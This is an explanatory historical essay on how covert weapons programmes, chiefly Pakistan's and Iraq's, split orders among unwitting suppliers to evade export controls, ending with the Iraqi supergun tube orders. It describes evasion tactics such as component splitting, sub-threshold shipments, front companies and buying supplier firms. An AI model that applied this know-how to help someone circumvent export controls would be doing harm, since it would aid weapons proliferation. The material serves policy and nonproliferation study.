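# Order splitting and unwitting suppliers in weapons procurement networks

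## What does a weapons programme have to buy, and what does each seller see?

Order splitting is the practice of dividing a purchase among several sellers, buyers, shipments or stages of manufacture, so that no single order shows what the whole is for. Covert weapons programmes have used it since at least the 1970s. Iraq ordered a giant gun in pieces from European firms in the late 1980s, and the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that bought for Pakistan's nuclear programme and later sold to Libya. Some of the firms that filled such orders were unwitting suppliers, which made or sold a part without knowing it was for a weapons programme, while others knew or preferred not to ask.

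Governments try to stop this trade mainly through export controls, which require a firm to get a government licence before it sends certain goods abroad. Whether a divided order gets past those controls depends on what the programme needs and how much of the order each person handling it can see.

### Why programmes buy abroad

Few states can make everything a modern weapon requires. In the speech *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, Fitzpatrick (2007) told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, that every country that has developed nuclear weapons had key help from technology it obtained elsewhere. Even the American wartime bomb project drew on foreign expertise. Fitzpatrick counted at least a dozen countries that had tried to get nuclear technology secretly, and said the trade is often not plainly illegal because buyers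 look for gaps in national rules.

Little of what a weapons programme buys looks like a weapon. The programme needs materials, machine tools to shape them, instruments, power supplies, software and technical know-how. Much of this is also used in civilian factories. *Handbook of best practices for strategic trade control enforcement at ports* (Osborne, 2023) notes that a lathe can be used to make cars or ballistic missiles, and that fermenters are essential for making both vaccines and biological weapons. Such goods are called dual-use items, a term for any good, material, program or technology with both civil and military uses.

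The problem is much older than the term. In the seventeenth century, the jurist Hugo Grotius considered which cargoes a state at war might seize. He sorted goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war, and those useful in both war and peace. He thought the treatment of the third group should depend on the state of the war, and officials still have to decide case by case how to treat such goods.

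A part that is decisive for a weapon can be routine for the firm that makes it. Inverters, for example, control the electrical supply to motors in elevators and many other machines. A small subset of them also suits gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history based on British archives, shows that by 1976 the British government knew Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters. It concluded from those purchases that Pakistan was building a centrifuge programme. A salesman taking the order would normally lack the context that officials had.

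In January 1979, a British official called such goods "grey area" items, "with respectable uses, usually outside the nuclear field". The official saw two bad options. Britain could treat every export of them as if it were for a sensitive use, which would seriously harm British trade, or it could allow exports whenever the stated use seemed reasonable and accept that some buyers would divert the goods.

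### One export, from enquiry to delivery

In an honest sale, a car-parts factory might approach a foreign maker of precision lathes through an intermediary, a trader or agent who stands between the maker and the end user, here the factory. To quote a price, the maker's sales engineer needs to know what the machine has to do, how accurate it must be, how many the customer wants and by when. The maker learns rather little about the customer from these details. The agent, by contrast, often knows who is paying but not what the accuracy figure implies.

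Next the maker has to find out whether the lathe is on a control list, a government's published list of items that need a licence before export. This is hard because the lists rarely name products. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, points out that the EU's dual-use list has no entry called "infrared cameras". It instead has a long technical definition of a kind of detector, and somebody has to decide whether the product fits it. The company decides first, with help from officials, then the licensing officer who reads the application, and finally the customs officer who sees the crate, and any of them can get it wrong.

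If the lathe is listed, the maker applies for a licence and supports the application with an end-user certificate, a signed statement by the buyer naming the end user and the end use. The licensing office relies on this certificate for information about a factory it has never visited, so the information is only as reliable as the person who signed it. According to Fitzpatrick, Khan's network systematically falsified these certificates.

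In the British procedure, as Osborne describes it, the licensing team first checks the end user against sanctions lists and watch lists, some of them confidential, for any link to weapons of mass destruction. Specialists then assess whether the item is the one described in the control list. The team can ask the applicant for more information or consult other departments before it decides. It sees more of the transaction than anyone else in government, but it still has to take much of what the exporter says on trust, because in many cases only staff at the exporter or the manufacturer know the product well enough to say whether it meets the definition.

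If the office refuses, it tells customs, in case the firm tries to ship anyway. If it agrees, the exporter receives the licence, prepares the shipping papers and enters a customs declaration. From here on, people see less of the machine itself. Carriers have legal duties too, which according to Muscat in *Securing the Supply Chain Through Transport Sector Cooperation* include screening end uses and restricted parties, but they work mostly from the paperwork. So does customs. The tariff codes on a declaration are less specific than the codes on a control list. *Where there's a will, there's a way*, an article on training customs services, explains that the details that determine whether an item is controlled are in technical documents, not in the shipping papers or on a scanner screen. Some declarations give little more description than "spare parts". Ports also make their money by moving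 cargo quickly, and officers at a port of transshipment, where goods pass through a third country on the way to their real destination, often get the shipping information very late.

The lathe finally reaches the factory. The end user has had the fullest view throughout, because only the factory's managers know what other machines are in the hall and what the lathe will make.

All these checks depend on the lathe being on a list. If it had been slightly less accurate, it might have fallen outside the definition. The maker would then ordinarily not have had to apply for a licence, and the licensing office would not have heard of the sale.

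### The international arrangements

Each country decides its own export licences, but one country's refusal achieves little if a supplier in another country will sell. Supplier governments have therefore tried to agree on common lists of goods to control. For nuclear goods they do this in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates its founding to 1975. The year before, India had exploded a nuclear device with the help of technology that Canada and the United States had supplied. The group now has 48 participating governments. It is voluntary and works by consensus. Each government applies the agreed guidelines through its own law, approves or refuses its own exports, and notifies the others when it refuses a dual-use export.

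The guidelines that the group published in 1978 covered a "trigger list" of items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Exporting one triggers a requirement for IAEA inspection in the receiving country. The group did not control dual-use items until fourteen years later, although the governments knew of the gap. Stewart traces the delay largely to a dispute over whether to supply only buyers that opened all their nuclear activities to inspection. France refused to make this a condition, the United States turned its attention to other forums, and the full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. To keep inverters from Pakistan in 1978, Britain had to approach other governments one by one. It approached five whose firms it believed made the devices and six whose firms might. Some countries agreed to controls, but coverage remained patchy.

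This changed after the Gulf War of 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed how much a state could do with goods that no nuclear list covered. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a large part of the Iraqi effort had gone into acquiring unlisted dual-use items and using them to build items on the trigger list. In 1992 the group adopted a separate dual-use list, which had 67 categories according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI. The group still revises the list regularly. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the group's chair at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, noted that the treaty's article on nuclear exports does not cover dual-use equipment, so control over it rests on the voluntary guidelines and on national law. Similar groups of governments keep lists for chemical and biological goods, for missiles,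 and for conventional arms and their related technology.

States outside these groups had no general duty to control exports until the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted a few months after Khan's network was exposed. To keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading, the resolution obliges every state to set up controls on export, transit, transshipment and re-export, along with end-user controls and penalties. UNICRI's *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), a UN guide, describes the aim as securing an item from production to end user, but the resolution contains no list of items to control and only calls on states to draw up their own "when necessary". Fitzpatrick thought it regrettable that there was no universal standard for carrying out this duty.

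### The weakness of a list

Evans writes that any export control system rests on three assumptions: governments can define the items to be controlled, they know who must not get them, and they can control the transfer. Splitting an order strains especially the first two.

In list-based export control, the item determines whether a firm needs a licence, and officials weigh the end use and end user only if it does. They would normally never consider the purpose of buying an unlisted item. The lists also can't include everything useful to a weapons programme. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group considers a new dual-use entry, its participants ask whether weapons programmes have actually sought the item and whether controlling it would be feasible and useful. They also consider how many firms make it and how much of it goes to civil industry. By these sensible criteria, a common part with thousands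 of civil customers is a weak candidate for listing, even though such parts are the easiest for a covert programme to buy.

Rewording a control-list entry can shift the difficulty but not remove it. Most entries set a technical threshold so that only items with especially desirable performance need a licence, and a buyer can look for something just below that threshold. A broader entry would close the gap but bring in many more applications from ordinary firms. A narrower entry is easier for exporters to apply, but governments must keep revising it as technology changes. Evans adds that a very exact public description can come close to being a blueprint.

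Combinations are a harder problem, and I doubt that better wording would solve it.

Combinations are a harder problem, and better wording would probably not solve it. An entry can describe a component, or a whole system with the components specially designed for it. It cannot describe the link between an ordinary lathe sold in one country and an ordinary furnace sold in another, because that link exists only in the buyer's plans. Iraq turned unlisted goods into listed equipment after delivery, where no licensing officer was checking. Governments have added catch-all clauses, which require a licence for an unlisted item when its end use or end user is of concern. Osborne's example is heat-resistant paint for a company linked to the makers of ballistic missiles, a case the clause can catch only if somebody already knows about the link.

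### Three things hidden from a seller

A seller may not know what other parts are being bought, who the real buyer is, or what the purchase is for. Buyers hide each of these facts in a different way, and different people are able to discover each one.

The other parts are whatever the buyer is ordering elsewhere. Sellers rarely see those orders even in honest trade, since a car-parts factory has no reason to tell the lathe maker where it buys its furnaces. A buyer can therefore hide them without lying. The lathe maker could check all its own paperwork and find nothing wrong, because the evidence is in other firms' order books, possibly in other countries. To find it, someone has to compare orders from several firms.

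Hiding the real buyer usually requires lying, or at least using another company's name. A front company places the order in its own name, or an end-user certificate names a firm that will pass the goods on. A single order can be enough to expose the deception if the seller or an official checks whether the named end user exists and has any use for the goods.

The purpose can stay hidden even when the seller knows who the buyer is. A state-owned engineering firm with civil and military workshops can order a lathe under its own name and describe a civil use, and for an unlisted item it may not have to describe any use. Technical knowledge helps the seller most in this case. A specialist who knows which inverters suit a centrifuge may guess the purpose from the specification, while a general trader would see only an electrical part.

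A seller who knows one of these three facts can sometimes infer another. Two ordinary parts may point to a weapon when the same person sees both, and an order for ordinary paint may seem suspicious once the seller recognises the customer. A careful buyer therefore has reason to hide more than one of the three, even from a firm that supplies only a minor part.

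## In what ways have orders been divided?

Buyers for weapons programmes have divided their purchases in four main ways, all of which Iraq used in the 1980s. They have ordered a system as separate components, split the manufacture of one part among several firms, kept each order too small to draw officials' attention, and used several buyers to seek the same item.

Much more is known about Iraq's secret buying than about any other country's. Albright (2001), in *Preventing Illegal Exports*, notes that no other country has described its buying in such detail. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced Iraq to account for its programme, and IAEA inspectors checked the answers against suppliers' and intelligence records. Pakistan never gave such an account. The evidence on its purchases comes largely from governments that were trying to stop them, so unnoticed orders are probably missing.

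### Separate components

Pakistan first tried to buy a whole plant for extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel. France had contracted to supply it but cancelled the deal in 1978. The National Security Archive (2011), a research institute in Washington, published a cable from that September in which a source in the French president's office reported that Pakistan meant to finish the plant alone. Pakistan had already made enquiries in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid.

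Khan bought the parts of a centrifuge plant separately. Albright testified to the US Congress in 2007 (*Nuclear Black Markets*) that Khan was the first to realise that Western firms would sell the means to make nuclear weapons piecemeal. Fitzpatrick links Pakistan's switch from buying complete units to buying individual components with the stricter export controls of the late 1970s. Pakistan also built workshops to make as many parts as it could itself. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, repeats the claim by Henk Slebos, one of Khan's main suppliers, that he worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies. Slebos may have been boasting, but a programme that buys this way clearly has to deal with many firms.

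The best-documented example is the inverters made by Emerson Electric Industrial Controls of Swindon, which worried British officials in 1976. Locke's *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan* (1978), a British paper attached to a State Department memorandum, describes how officials learned that Pakistan wanted the inverters for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. The officials suspected that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant but could find no legal power to stop the export. A parliamentary question in Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978) named a German company called Team as the purchaser of inverters for Pakistan. Early in 1978 Emerson received a new enquiry with a slightly different specification, and this time officials had a chance to change the rules before any export.

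The controls still came late. A minister confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979) that the government brought inverters of the relevant kind under control on 9 November 1978. The MP who had asked the question said that a third of the order had already gone to Pakistan and that the rest was sitting finished in the factory, and the minister did not dispute this.

Ordering components separately hides each purchase from the suppliers of the others. Neither Emerson nor the British officials knew what else was being bought. Export rules also considered components separately. A British speaking note, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 37-38 from FCO 372113* (2023), explained that supplier governments had left such goods off the trigger list because each seemed less significant on its own and was not solely for nuclear use. American analysts expected Pakistan to pursue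 plutonium, and had judged it "highly unlikely" that a country could start a secret centrifuge programme without giving some sign of it. A single suspicious order in 1976 did not expose Pakistan's centrifuge programme. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), the discovery came in 1978, when British customs officials noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases.

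This method requires the buyer to put everything together and to replace whatever a government manages to block. Pakistan was well placed to do so with inverters. Nonproarchive's *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a file in which British officials noted that an earlier contract had left Pakistan with similar devices, trained engineers and full information on the design. An ordinary electronics manufacturer could make more, or Pakistan could build them from bought components. Britain therefore extended the control to parts and sub-assemblies in 1979, as Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1979 vol 969 c431W* (1979) records, but Pakistan soon learned to copy the inverters anyway.

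In 1980 Emerson told the Department of Energy about another possible order for Pakistan, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). The company had lost money on a previous contract with Weargate, a Swansea firm that manufactured nothing. It was willing to fill the new order but now understood how the sale would look if it became known.

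Iraq went further and chose a technology that suited the method. In 1981 it settled on an old electromagnetic process for enriching uranium, partly because no nuclear control list covered the main equipment. exportcontrols.info's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of National Export Control Regulations and Laws*, one of a set of case studies by Albright's research institute, concludes that neither the suppliers nor Western intelligence agencies learned of the programme while Iraq was buying for it. Its extent became known only after UN inspections began in April 1991.

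For its later centrifuge programme, Iraq gave drawings of individual components to four firms in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, seeking enough parts for 50 prototype machines. Some of the firms were also selling Iraq machine tools, and Iraq presented the components as samples to test the tools' output. One of the four, the Swiss toolmaker Schaublin, made about 40 different parts. exportcontrols.info's *Schaublin, S.A* reports that the company's officials have said they did not know what the parts were for. Iraq had not settled its design and knew the parts might become obsolete, but it was more afraid of being unable to buy them later.

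Anyone who sees several components together may recognise their real purpose. In 1989 an American company, Consarc, told the US Commerce Department that it wanted to sell Iraq a furnace, to go with three others from Consarc and its Scottish subsidiary. Iraq said it wanted to make artificial limbs for war victims. According to *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks the arms trade, the four furnaces together went far beyond that purpose and would have made an excellent production line for bomb and missile parts. Commerce told Consarc that it needed no licence for the furnace. The White House blocked the shipment only after somebody outside the government alerted the Pentagon in June 1990.

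### Unfinished parts

A buyer can also divide the work of making a single part. One firm supplies the metal, a second roughly shapes it, and a third, or the buyer's own workshop, cuts it to its final shape. This mainly hides the part's purpose, since a roughly shaped piece of metal looks like many others. According to Fitzpatrick, Pakistan sought such unfinished products because export controls did not necessarily cover them.

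In April 1990 an Iraqi front company ordered 1,000 forgings, pieces of metal pressed roughly into shape, from the Swiss firm SMB, describing them as car parts. exportcontrols.info's *SMB Schmiedemeccanica S.A* reports that the head of the IAEA's inspection team in Iraq thought the drawings did look like transmission gears and might have fooled anyone unfamiliar with centrifuges. SMB understood that the steel would come from Germany, and its director said the firm did not check the steel's composition. An expert from a European centrifuge company was surprised that a forging company would not need to know this.

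The order looked suspiciously small. The Iraqis had asked for a price on 4,000 pieces but then wanted only 1,000, too few to justify the cost of tooling, and a car factory would presumably have needed far more gears. The director wanted to refuse but gave in when they called it a trial that could lead to a major order. In July 1990 German customs, acting on a tip, seized 888 of the pieces at Frankfurt airport. The Swiss authorities dropped their investigation two years later because, owing to a mistranslation, the control list did not cover the steel.

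Documents seldom show a buyer and seller agreeing to divide a contract, but a German case comes close. In 1986 H+H Metalform, a small maker of machines that form metal tubes, agreed to supply a Taiwanese military research institute. One of its owners later said that the machine was for rocket bodies. The two sides settled on an order for a single machine to make gas bottles and various cylinders. The institute was to order the metal blanks and the matching tool separately, which would further disguise the end use. A German licensing officer who saw only the first contract would have seen a plausible list of civil products and no order for the metal blanks.

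German courts later closed part of this gap. In 1998 Ernest Piffl, managing director of Team GmbH, was sentenced to three and a half years in prison for exporting thousands of unfinished centrifuge parts to Pakistan, according to exportcontrols.info's *Team GmbH and Ernest Piffl*. This was apparently the same Team that had bought the inverters. The judge reasoned that the parts could only be used in centrifuges and treated them in law as finished components. That reasoning would do little to control a forging that could equally well become a gear.

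### Small quantities

Some rules apply only above a certain amount, which gives a buyer a reason to order less at a time. Fitzpatrick reports that Iraq often placed many orders for an item, each smaller than the amount that triggered controls. Iraq calculated, usually correctly, that a government that stopped one of these orders would not search hard for the others.

Alfred Hempel, a German trader, did much the same with heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. About twenty tons of it in a reactor can yield enough plutonium for one bomb a year, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Testimony*. In the 1980s Hempel supplied India from China, Norway and the Soviet Union, often in shipments just under the 1,000 kilograms at which the rules required notification. Supplying one such reactor this way would have taken at least eighteen to twenty shipments, each with its own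 paperwork and handlers.

Splitting an order by quantity hides the other orders, more from officials than from the seller, but it does not disguise the goods or their purpose. Hempel's best-known diversion depended on a false destination rather than on splitting. The Wisconsin Project's *Germanys Heavy Water Laundry* (2017) records that in 1983 his company bought 15.18 tons of heavy water from Norway, more than half of what it bought there between 1976 and 1986. The shipment was supposed to go to West Germany but went through Switzerland and Dubai to India.

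The Risk Report's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* draws on an extensive paper trail of shipping declarations, company audits and diplomatic cables, which give cargo amounts, flight numbers and, in one case, the bribes. These records show that at least 80 tons of Soviet and 26.5 tons of Norwegian heavy water reached India between 1983 and 1989, although India denies having imported any secretly. They did little to help Norway, which stopped all but tiny research exports in 1989 and announced in 1992 that it had no legal means of making India return the water.

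### Rules that add orders together

Lawmakers who set a threshold can require related transactions to count as one. The US Export Administration Regulations, for example, have an exception that lets firms export some listed goods without a licence when an order is below a set value, but it forbids splitting an order to fit under the limit. The exception also caps the total that one recipient can get each year under a single control-list entry, which limits even a series of separate small orders.

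US banking law has a similar rule for cash. Banks must report cash transactions above a threshold, long set at $10,000. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than the threshold in one business day. Breaking up transactions to avoid the report is a crime known as structuring, even if the money was obtained legally.

Both rules work only if someone can see the related transactions. A bank can compare one customer's deposits at different branches. An exporter can add up its own sales to one recipient, but not those of a competitor in another country. Iraq spread its orders across several countries. A ban on splitting can still help afterwards, because investigators who find the other orders can treat the division itself as an offence.

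### Several buyers for one item

Fitzpatrick writes that Pakistan, Iraq and Iran often sent two or even three agents or front companies after the same product so that at least one purchase would succeed. This hides the real buyer, since each seller deals with a different customer, and makes a refusal less damaging. The Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Used American-Built Plant to Develop A-Arms* reports that the United States refused to license a precision grinder for an Iraqi factory, and that investigators believe Iraq then got one from a foreign company. Britain approached other governments about the inverters in 1978 to prevent this, according to a note summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023).

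It is normal for one customer to ask several makers for a price, so it was not odd that Emerson was competing with an American and a West German firm. It would be much odder for several apparently unrelated customers to ask for the same unusual specification, but a maker would notice this only if more than one of them approached it.

Extra buyers make purchases more expensive. Khan told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that front companies in Japan, Singapore and elsewhere had added commissions of 15 to 25 percent, according to exportcontrols.info. Fitzpatrick says procurement agents often paid Western manufacturers up to 50 percent above the market price. The agents were also a risk. Iraq once dropped a British middleman after a trip to China, and a newsletter soon reported that China was helping Iraq make specialised magnets. The Iraqis were convinced that the middleman was taking revenge.

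An intermediary may hide the buyer without making the order look innocent. In 1988 Iraq arranged to buy 100 tonnes of a high-strength steel through a Pakistani middleman based in Britain, who got it from an Austrian steelmaker. A former senior member of the IAEA inspection team said the steelmaker believed the middleman was acting for Pakistan, which, like Iraq, had a secret centrifuge programme.

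### Buying the supplier

Iraq also bought some of its suppliers. The best-known was Matrix Churchill, an old British machine-tool maker. HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996) reports that TMG Engineering bought it in 1987, that another company, TDG, controlled TMG, and that Iraq controlled both. Al Arabi, a Baghdad trading company that served as a front for government purchases, was behind TDG. TDG collected requests from Iraqi state factories, found foreign firms to quote for them and usually took a 5 percent commission. It always insisted that it was a private civilian business. In 1989 it joined the company of Gerald Bull, the designer of the supergun, in buying a former aircraft factory in Northern Ireland. The British government refused financial help once it learned who owned the factory, and the owners sold it at a profit.

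Al Arabi also secretly bought half of H+H Metalform for 5.5 million marks in July 1987, after German banks had refused the firm a loan. The firm's first Iraqi contract was worth about 27 million, compared with total sales of about one million in 1984. Over three years H+H filed roughly 20 export applications for missile-related goods, all declaring a civil use. One covered a press without its tooling. According to exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform*, the German licensing office had fewer than 100 employees for about 100,000 applications a year, none with expertise in missiles. German prosecutors discovered the Iraqi share only around 1992, through a notarised record of the agreement that ended it.

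After a purchase like this, Iraq had influence inside the firm, and the firm depended on its orders, so Iraq no longer had to deceive the seller as an outside customer. The main party left to mislead was the licensing office, and some of these offices were not hard to mislead.

US licences for exports to Iraq suggest that much concealment was unnecessary. Between 1985 and 1990 the Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion worth of sensitive exports there. The Wisconsin Project went through the department's list and found that front companies for every known nuclear, chemical and missile site in Iraq had bought American computers. Commerce did not refer many cases to the State and Energy Departments, although its procedures required it to. A group of agencies that reviewed nuclear exports saw only 24 of the 771 approved cases. The Wisconsin Project's study is partly an argument for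 Congress to take licensing away from Commerce, but it gives case numbers and dates for many of the decisions it criticises.

Some buyers hid very little. In early 1988, a purchasing agent for Iraq's Scud missile programme bought $1.4 million of machine tools and lasers after stating that they were for general military repair, including "rocketcases". The US Commerce Department approved both sales. By early 1989, the CIA was worried enough to call all the export agencies to a special meeting on Iraq. Commerce declined to attend, saying its "judgment might be contaminated".

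## How was the Iraqi supergun ordered in pieces?

Iraq bought its giant gun as separate components from firms in at least seven European countries. The project, called Babylon, began in 1988. Walter Somers, a steel forging company in the English Midlands, received one of the first enquiries and told British officials in June 1988 that it was suspicious. Customs officers first stopped a shipment in April 1990, and by then most of the British tubes had probably left the country.

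### The gun and its designer

Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery expert, wanted to launch satellites from a gun because this might be cheaper than rockets. He had worked on the idea in the 1960s in a project called HARP. His company, Space Research Corporation (SRC), later operated from Brussels. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bizarre Story of Saddam Hussein's Failed "Supergun"*, Bull went to prison for SRC's illegal arms sales to South Africa, and Iraq gave him $25 million in 1988.

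Iraq planned two full-size guns, each with a barrel 156 metres long and a bore of one metre. A smaller prototype had a barrel about 46 metres long and a bore of 350 millimetres. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Bull built the prototype for horizontal tests in the summer of 1989, and that it later stood on a mountainside at Jabal Hamrayn, ninety miles north of Baghdad.

An Iraqi general who defected said that the big gun was meant for long-range attack. It would have been a poor weapon, since nobody could turn or raise the barrel to aim it. Sir Richard Scott, the judge who later led the official inquiry into British exports to Iraq, called the project "an almost unbelievable concept". Its implausibility probably helped to hide it. An official wondering whether a tube could be a gun barrel would naturally have compared it with existing guns, and none was nearly as large.

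### Who received the orders

A barrel of that length has to be made in sections, so the order was split partly for engineering reasons. The sections came from Britain, where Somers made tubes for the prototype and Sheffield Forgemasters, a Yorkshire steelmaker, made them for the full-size gun.

The parts that would have looked more like a gun came from elsewhere. In a question recorded in Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, an MP linked the Swiss firm Von Roll to breechblocks, which close the rear end of a barrel, and recoil systems, which absorb the kick. The minister who replied neither confirmed nor denied this. A House of Commons motion, *Conduct Of The Honourable Member For Thanet South And The Scott Inquiry*, named the Belgian company PRB as the maker of the propellant. Firms in Germany, France, Spain and Italy received other orders. The evidence on the continental firms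 is thinner than on the British ones, and some of it comes from MPs who were attacking the government at the time.

The two British firms saw only tubes, and the cover story was that these were for a petrochemical plant. This was plausible because factories make polyethylene, a common plastic, by joining small molecules into long chains at very high pressure, a process called polymerisation, and might reasonably buy heavy steel tubes for it. The story also had a legal advantage. Nicholas Ridley, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, told the Commons in April 1990 that exporters needed no licence for petrochemical material (Hansard, 1990).

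Gordon Brown, then the opposition's trade spokesman, doubted this. He pointed to a section of the 1987 control order that could have required a licence for petrochemical pipes, and argued that three departments should have met to discuss it. Ridley did not address the point. If Brown was right, officials could have required a licence even if they fully believed the cover story.

The Forgemasters order mainly hid what the tubes were for, since they were openly going to Iraq. In its first enquiry to Somers, SRC also hid the real buyer. Forgemasters had little commercial reason to find out what happened to its tubes later because, as Ridley understood it, the company was paid when the goods left its works.

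### The enquiries of 1988

In June 1988 SRC asked Somers to make two steel tubes. A note of 5 July 1988 from MI5's files, quoted in Scott's report and reprinted in The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure*, records that Somers was suspicious, partly because SRC had not said who the customer was or what the tubes were for. Somers reported the approach to the Defence Intelligence Staff, part of the Ministry of Defence. MI5 sent Scott the note only in April 1993, having apparently just found it.

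Rex Bayliss of Somers also went to Sir Hal Miller, a Conservative MP, because the company wanted the Ministry of Defence to clear the project. Miller told Scott's inquiry in 1993 that he had "bullied civil servants" until he reached an intelligence officer. According to The Independent's *Supergun evidence withheld*, he said he had alerted the trade and defence departments and the intelligence services that June. Miller was defending the firm and his own credibility, so he had reason to make the warning sound as clear as possible. But the MI5 note supports his main point, that Somers had suspicions and officials knew about them.

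Meanwhile Somers asked the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI), which issued export licences, whether it needed one to send metal tubes to SRC in Belgium. The DTI asked the Ministry of Defence for advice, and a metallurgist from the ministry spoke to the company by telephone on 16 and 22 June. According to Hansard (1991), a defence minister told Parliament that the tubes were "almost certainly pressure vessels of some kind" and that their function was unclear. The ministry then told the DTI that it could not establish a military use for them, according to an answer in Hansard (1992).

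The MI5 note gives a different impression of the ministry's view. It records that Bill Weir, a scientific officer there and perhaps the man on the telephone, listed gun barrels and pressure vessels among the likely uses. He thought use in the nuclear industry was possible but unlikely.

These accounts do not quite contradict each other. A gun barrel and a pressure vessel both have to hold gas at high pressure, and an expert with two telephone calls to go on could easily fail to establish which one Somers was making. But the DTI seems to have treated the advice as if the ministry had ruled out a military use, when it had only failed to establish one. The DTI told Somers that no licence was needed.

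The second firm, Sheffield Forgemasters, asked in July whether it needed a licence to send tubes to Iraq for the polymerisation of polyethylene. In John Major Archive's *PMQT Written Answers* (1990), the Prime Minister confirmed that both departments had been involved in the Somers case but only the DTI in the Forgemasters one. Forgemasters also learned that it needed no licence.

Somers came back to the DTI in August. Ridley described this enquiry as related to "that contract", apparently meaning the polyethylene contract he had just mentioned. If so, two firms had now asked about tubes for the same supposed plant in Iraq, and one had already told the government of its suspicions. The DTI again decided that no licence was needed.

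The export control list was less of a problem here than with the inverters for Pakistan. Military equipment, including gun parts, already needed a licence in 1988, and Ridley said the DTI would have refused one for these tubes if it had known their purpose. But officials could apply the rule only if they recognised the tubes as gun parts.

Miller told the Commons that he had made an offer to three parts of government on behalf of Somers. The company could withdraw from the contract, fulfil it in a way that let the authorities trace the goods, or carry on. He said he had repeated the offer a year later. Somers continued with the contract.

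Of these choices, tracing would probably have taught the government most. A withdrawal would have deprived Iraq of one supplier, but it would also have warned SRC that somebody was suspicious, and SRC could then have approached another forge. Tracing the tubes might have led officials to the prototype, and from there to whoever was making the larger parts. It would have required knowingly letting possible gun barrels leave the country. Officials might reasonably have been reluctant to do that, but they let the tubes leave anyway and did not trace them.

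### Why nobody joined the two orders

In his 1996 report, Scott attributed the missed connection largely to poor record-keeping. The DTI made no record at the time of what Miller and Bayliss had told it, and no record of its own advice to Somers. Neither the DTI nor the Ministry of Defence kept an adequate record of what they had said to each other. Scott concluded that export licensing officials were therefore in no position to see the connection between the Somers and Forgemasters orders.

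As a result, officials treated the July enquiry as a new case. An official who looked for earlier enquiries about large steel tubes would not have found the warning. The Ministry of Defence might have remembered the Somers tubes, since its expert had discussed them only weeks before, but nobody asked the ministry about Forgemasters.

Departments already exchanged information about suspected breaches of export controls at a series of meetings called the Restricted Enforcement Unit. Scott found that officials from the Ministry of Defence, the DTI and MI5 had failed to use this system in June and July 1988. If the ministry did think that gun barrels were a likely use, he wrote, it was "a serious omission" not to tell the unit and the DTI.

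He made the same conditional criticism of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), the foreign intelligence agency. One of its officers, whom the report calls Mr C2, insisted that the service had known in June 1988 of SRC's attempt to get tubes from Somers, "probably intended for use as gun-barrels". Scott did not settle how much MI6 had known that summer, which would have been hard with so few records from the time. Blackhurst, Cooper and Hellier (1996) note in *100 damning criticisms by Scott that MPs must consider today* that he also had trouble tracing the relevant papers.

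Secrecy also hindered licensing decisions. The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* quotes Scott's finding that the responsible official in the DTI's licensing unit was at times unable to read intelligence reports because his security clearance had not come through. He therefore could not always see the secret evidence about a buyer when deciding what a tube was for.

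It is less certain that joining the orders would have exposed the gun. Two orders for steel tubes would be normal for a real petrochemical plant. The name SRC was a better clue, though not decisive. Brown thought it should have been enough, since the company was known for its military interests and had no reputation in petrochemicals. Ridley, replying to another MP, said that many of SRC's projects had been civil. Still, an official who had both enquiries and the Somers warning would have had good reason to ask Iraq for the plans of its plant, or at least to show the Forgemasters drawings to the Ministry of Defence.

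### How the government found the gun

The next clue came from Paul Grecian, an arms dealer who ran Ordtech, a munitions company with close ties to the Iraqis. He regularly passed information to a detective he had met through a rugby club. In September 1989 he told the detective that Iraq was building a gun with a range of 600 miles. A month later he added that Gerald Bull of SRC was running the project and had hired twenty people for it, according to *Chance and friendship led to discovery of Iraqi supergun* (Blackhurst, 1995).

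By October 1989, the government had information from Grecian linking SRC to a huge Iraqi gun, and information from the previous year's enquiries linking it to steel tubes from Somers. Parts had been leaving Britain since early 1989.

In December MI6 reported in its weekly digest that Iraq was in the early stages of developing "an ultra long-range gun". The digest went to the Prime Minister's office, among others. Scott found that ministers received the information in an abbreviated form that gave no hint that British companies were involved. A reader would have taken it for news about Iraqi weapons research and had no reason to ask the DTI about licences.

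MI6 was searching Europe for the makers of the gun, after a tip from Israeli intelligence, when David James telephoned. James was chairman of Eagle Trust, the former parent company of Somers. According to Connett (1993), in *Factory visit 'led to supergun discovery'*, James told the inquiry that on a routine visit to the works he had noticed three odd pipes, one with a "thumping great muzzle like a strip-cartoon siege gun". Peter Mitchell, the managing director of Somers, assured him that the pipes were for an Iraqi petrochemical plant and that the authorities knew all about them and had cleared them.

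Somers had asked the government about the tubes, and the DTI had advised that no licence was needed. Mitchell's answer shows that people inside the firm could now treat that advice as proof that the order was innocent. James was not satisfied and called MI6.

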